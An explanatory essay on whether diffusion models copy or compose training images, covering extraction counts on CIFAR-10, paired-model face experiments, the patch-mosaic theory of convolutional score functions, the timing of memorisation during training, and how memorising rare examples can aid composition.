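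In a controlled experiment, researchers trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They generated about a million pictures and at first counted those within a distance of 0.05 of a training image. Nearly all of these were plain blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble many photographs without copying any of them.

They therefore divided the distance to the closest training image by half the average distance to the 50 closest. For one picture with a blue sky, the closest photograph was 0.06 away, but many others were about as close. If the average was 0.07, the ratio was 0.06 / 0.035 = 1.7. For a picture that was a copy, the closest photograph was 0.07 away and almost all the others were more than 0.2 away. If the average was 0.2, the ratio was 0.07 / 0.1 = 0.7. The copy has the lower ratio even though it is farther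 from its closest photograph. By this measure, the models had reproduced 1,280 different training images, or 2.5% of the collection.

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that this recovery depended on having a searchable training set. ImageNet is searchable, so DGN-AM's scenes could be tested in a similar way. The counts do not carry over to DGN-AM, because its generator was trained with a discriminator, as in GANs, and Nasr and colleagues extracted more than twice as much training data from diffusion models as from GANs.

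*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes "template verbatims", generated images that copy most of a training image but change parts of it. A comparison of whole images easily misses these copies. To recognise one, Webster had to find the original and mask the parts that differed. Newer systems still produced them, including some whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. An image can therefore be new as a whole even when most of its content comes from a single training image.

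### Two models trained on different faces

Another way to detect reliance on particular photographs is to replace them all and see whether the output changes. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues filtered a collection of face photographs for duplicates, then trained pairs of diffusion models on it, with no photographs shared between the two models in a pair. They gave both models the same random noise and compared the resulting faces.

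| Photographs per model | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | each model nearly reproduces one of its own photographs |
| 1,000 | the faces resemble training photographs but are distorted in places |
| 100,000 | the two models produce nearly identical faces, unlike any in their training sets |

With 100,000 training photographs, neither model can be relying on a particular photograph, because the other produces almost the same face without it. This is stronger evidence than a search for the closest image, because it does not depend on how one measures similarity to the training photographs. But it does not rule out copied pieces, because 100,000 faces include many similar cheeks and chins, and two models could assemble nearly the same face from different photographs.

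As the photographs differed, the agreement must come from what faces have in common and from how such networks learn. Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined how the networks remove noise. In effect, a network splits a noisy picture y into patterns eₖ, multiplies each by a factor λₖ and adds them up again:

f(y) = Σₖ λₖ ⟨y, eₖ⟩ eₖ,

where ⟨y, eₖ⟩ is the strength of the pattern in y. If the pattern has strength c in the clean picture and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best factor is c² / (c² + σ²). With σ = 1, a pattern of strength 3 keeps 90% of its value and one of strength 0.5 keeps 20%. The patterns adapt to the picture, with waves that run along its contours and across its even surfaces. The networks favoured such patterns even for artificial images where others would have worked better, so this preference comes partly from the networks themselves. It happens to suit photographs.

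### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that a diffusion model can produce new faces. This is surprising because a model that learned its task perfectly would never produce a new face, for reasons Kamb and Ganguli (2025) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*.

During training, a program mixes each training image xᵢ with noise:

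x = √α · xᵢ + √(1 − α) · noise,

where α falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (nothing but noise). The model learns the score, which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and follows the score as the noise level falls. For a finite training set, one can write the perfect score exactly:

s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · (√α · xᵢ − x) / (1 − α).

Each term pulls the picture towards one training image. The weight wᵢ(x) is the probability that x is a noisy version of xᵢ and not of another training image, and is proportional to

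exp(−‖x − √α · xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − α))).

Suppose each image is a single pixel, the training set contains only black (−1) and white (+1), and the current value is 0.1, slightly closer to white. Ignoring the factor √α, the weight for white is 0.60 when the variance of the noise is 0.5. It rises to 0.88 at a variance of 0.1 and to more than 0.9999 at 0.02. The pull towards white also moves the pixel closer to white, which raises the weight further. With whole photographs, the same feedback drives the picture towards a single training image until the model reproduces it exactly.

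A diffusion model can therefore draw something new only if it fails to learn the perfect score function. Kamb and Ganguli looked for the kind of failure that would produce sensible new images instead of bad copies.

### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli found two limits in convolutional networks and worked out the best possible score function under each. The first is locality, which means that the change to a pixel at each step depends only on a patch of the image around it. The second is translation equivariance, which means that the network applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output in the same way.

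With equivariance alone, the model treats every shifted version of a training image as another training image, so it can produce only shifted copies of those images.

Locality has a much larger effect. The formula stays the same, except that each pixel now has its own weights, which depend only on how well the patch around it matches the corresponding patch in each training image. Pixels that are far apart may therefore converge on different training images. With locality alone, a patch of grass from the bottom left of a training image can appear only at the bottom left of a generated one, but with both limits it can appear anywhere.

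Kamb and Ganguli prove that every pixel in the finished picture has exactly the value at the centre of one training patch, the one most similar to the patch around that pixel. The picture is therefore a mosaic of overlapping training patches that fit together locally.

Their simplest example has two training images, one entirely black and the other entirely white, with patches of 3 by 3 pixels. Every pixel in the finished picture must have the colour that is in the majority in the patch around it. For a small count, take pictures six pixels wide whose edges wrap around, and consider only vertical stripes. A stripe one pixel wide is impossible, because its pixels would be in the minority in their own patches. Stripes of two or more pixels are allowed, which leaves these cases:

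| Picture | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| All black or all white | 2 |
| Black stripe 2 pixels wide, rest white | 6 |
| Black stripe 3 pixels wide, rest white | 6 |
| Black stripe 4 pixels wide, rest white | 6 |

Two training images allow 20 striped pictures, 18 of them new. The total rises to 46 at a width of eight pixels and to about 4.9 million at 32 pixels. Pictures with other shapes add many more.

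A generated yard might take its grass from one photograph and its wall from another. A search for a copy of the whole picture would then find nothing, even though the generator had copied both pieces. The yard would still be a composition by the definition used here if the combination were new. But the patches in this theory are squares of pixels that need not contain a recognisable part. A patch may show half a window and some brick, and locality only ensures that neighbouring patches fit together.

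### How well the theory predicts real networks

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two kinds of convolutional network, a ResNet and a U-Net. A U-Net shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again. They trained the networks on small pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, faces and the objects in CIFAR-10. For each test, they gave the same noise to the trained network and to their formula, which needs the training images but no training. They had to measure only the patch size in the trained networks, which shrinks as the noise disappears.

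The match was close, as measured by r², the share of the variation in pixel values that the prediction accounts for. The paper's summary gives medians of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best network on each dataset, while its detailed results range from 0.89 to 0.96 across networks and datasets.

Networks trained on clothes sometimes drew trousers with three legs or shirts with three arms, and the formula made the same mistakes from the same noise. Near the end, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so a leg develops on one side of the picture without any information about how many legs there are elsewhere. The pieces fit their immediate surroundings, but the overall arrangement is wrong.

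The edges of a picture give some information about position. Networks usually surround an image with zeros, so a patch that includes those zeros must be at an edge and will match only training patches from the same kind of edge. When Kamb and Ganguli made the edges wrap around instead, networks trained on digits produced something closer to a texture than to separate digits. In a picture of a yard, the lower edge could help keep the grass at the bottom.

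On faces, the U-Net drew better-structured pictures than the ResNet, and the version of the theory in which patches stay in their original positions described the face pictures better. The U-Net can use information from the whole picture, while each step of the ResNet uses an area at most 17 pixels wide in a picture 32 pixels wide. Eyes and mouths are in similar places in all the photographs, so a pixel's position is useful information for a network that can work it out.

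Many diffusion models also use attention, which lets distant regions of an image exchange information directly. Kamb and Ganguli tested how well their formula predicted the images from such a model trained on CIFAR-10. The median r² was about 0.77, against 0.48 for the perfect score function, which only copies training images. In the largest group of results, the model's image seemed to turn the formula's mosaic into a coherent object, often with a smoother background. The 0.48 is a reason for caution, because it means even a wrong theory can account for almost half the variation, perhaps by matching broad areas of light and dark.

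The theory does not directly explain the picnic areas, because DGN-AM's generator is not a diffusion model and three of its layers connect every input to every output. Any number in the code can therefore affect the whole picture. The generator could still reuse pieces of photographs, but locality would not be the reason.

### Where locality comes from

Locality may come from the training images as well as from the design of convolutional networks. Lukoianov and colleagues (2025) trace it to the fact that nearby pixels in those images tend to be similar. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) sets out their formula, which resembles Kamb and Ganguli's but uses the training data to calculate which pixels count when the model compares images. This calculation uses the Wiener filter, the best way to remove noise with weighted sums of pixels.

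An example with two pixels shows how this produces patches. Suppose each pixel has a variance of 1, and so does the noise. If the pixels' correlation is 0.9, as it might be for neighbours, the best estimate of one pixel gives its own noisy value a weight of 0.37 and the other's a weight of 0.28. If the correlation is 0.1, as it might be for distant pixels, the weights are 0.50 and 0.03. The filter therefore relies on neighbours and gives distant pixels almost no weight, although its design doesn't require this.

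It also relies less on neighbours as the noise falls. With a noise variance of 0.01, the weights for the closely correlated pair are 0.95 and 0.04. This would help explain why the patches in trained networks shrink towards the end.

If this account is right, the pieces a model can recombine depend on its training photographs. If tables always stood on grass in those photographs, the pixels of the table and the grass would vary together, and it would be harder for the model to separate them. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) likewise treats locality as a property that real data often have.

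The patches in these theories are still only regions of pixels. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) starts from data with explicit parts at several levels, in which small features combine into larger ones by the rules of a simple grammar. Diffusion models can learn such rules from examples and then build new combinations, and the number of examples they need grows as a power of the size of the data, not exponentially. This is closer to composing an image from grass, trees and houses, although the mathematics concerns artificial data. The theory predicts a sudden transition during generation, and Favero found it in both images and text, which suggests that natural data have a similar structure.

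### When copying begins during training

Locality cannot be a fixed limit in every network. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained U-Nets on only 100 photographs, the networks reproduced those photographs, so a U-Net can copy whole images. Whether it does depends on the number of training images and how long it is trained.

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) followed U-Nets through training on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as memorised if its distance from the closest training photograph was less than a third of its distance from the second closest. With the standard size of network, the quality of the faces stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs there were. Copies appeared much later, after about 300 steps for each photograph in the training set.

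A model trained on 1,024 photographs should therefore begin copying after about 307,000 steps, and one trained on 32,768 after about 9.8 million. After its faces become good and before copying begins, the model produces good faces that are not copies. With fewer than about 330 photographs, there is no such period, because copying begins before the faces become good.

Larger sets delay copying even when the model processes each photograph as often as it would in a smaller set. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using all the photographs in every step, and found that the delay still grew in proportion to the number of photographs. They explain it by the shape of the perfect score. Its smooth part is nearly the same for any large set of faces, while its rapidly varying part depends on the particular photographs. Networks learn smooth functions first, so they learn what faces have in common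 before they learn individual faces.

Larger networks reached both stages sooner. Above a certain training set size, a given network lacks the capacity to memorise, however long it trains. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) independently reaches similar conclusions and recommends stopping training before copying begins.

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) also finds that the training time before copying begins is proportional to the number of training images. It argues that this largely explains why large models rarely memorise, since they would have to train for longer than is practical. The copies from Stable Diffusion and Imagen are exceptions, and most were of images duplicated in the training data. A heavily duplicated picture appears in training far more often than others, so the model may learn its details while it is still learning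 only general features of the rest. Bonnaire and colleagues' measure would be unsuitable for such pictures, because the second closest training photograph would be almost as close as the closest.

According to these findings, a network trained on one set of photographs may compose images at one point in training and copy the photographs later. To judge whether a generator like DGN-AM's composed a picture, one would therefore need to know how long it had trained as well as which photographs it had learned from.

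### Rare examples that help with new combinations

Memorisation can also make composition possible. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) studied models that predict a number from an example's features. In their theory, each feature contributes a fixed amount to that number, and the model has to learn the amounts.

Suppose each object in a picture adds a fixed amount to a total, and grass, which is common, adds 2. A sundial appears in only one training picture, with grass, and the total is 5. A fountain also appears in only one, with grass, and the total is 6. A model that fits both pictures exactly learns that the sundial adds 3 and the fountain 4. It can then predict 9 for a yard with grass, a sundial and a fountain, even though no training picture contains all three. A model that treated the two unusual pictures as noise would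 predict 2.

Zhou, Ma and Ge prove that this works more generally if most training examples contain at most one rare feature. If the training totals contain random errors with variance σ², the expected squared error on a combination of t rare features, each seen once, is at most about σ²t. Each rare feature adds the error from its single example.

In one experiment, researchers trained neural networks to add three handwritten digits, with 9 as the rarest digit in training. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well on new combinations that included a 9, while one that processed all three as a single picture did much worse.

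In another experiment, the researchers added characters from other alphabets, each of which appeared exactly once in training. Networks that handled the pictures separately gave correct sums for new examples with two of these characters, as long as they had memorised the training data. When a strong penalty on large weights prevented memorisation, these networks did much worse.

Memorising rare examples therefore helped only networks that could also treat the parts separately. Here the researchers built in this separation by giving the network one digit at a time. A generator trained on photographs receives the grass, the sundial and the fountain in the same picture and has to learn the boundaries between them.
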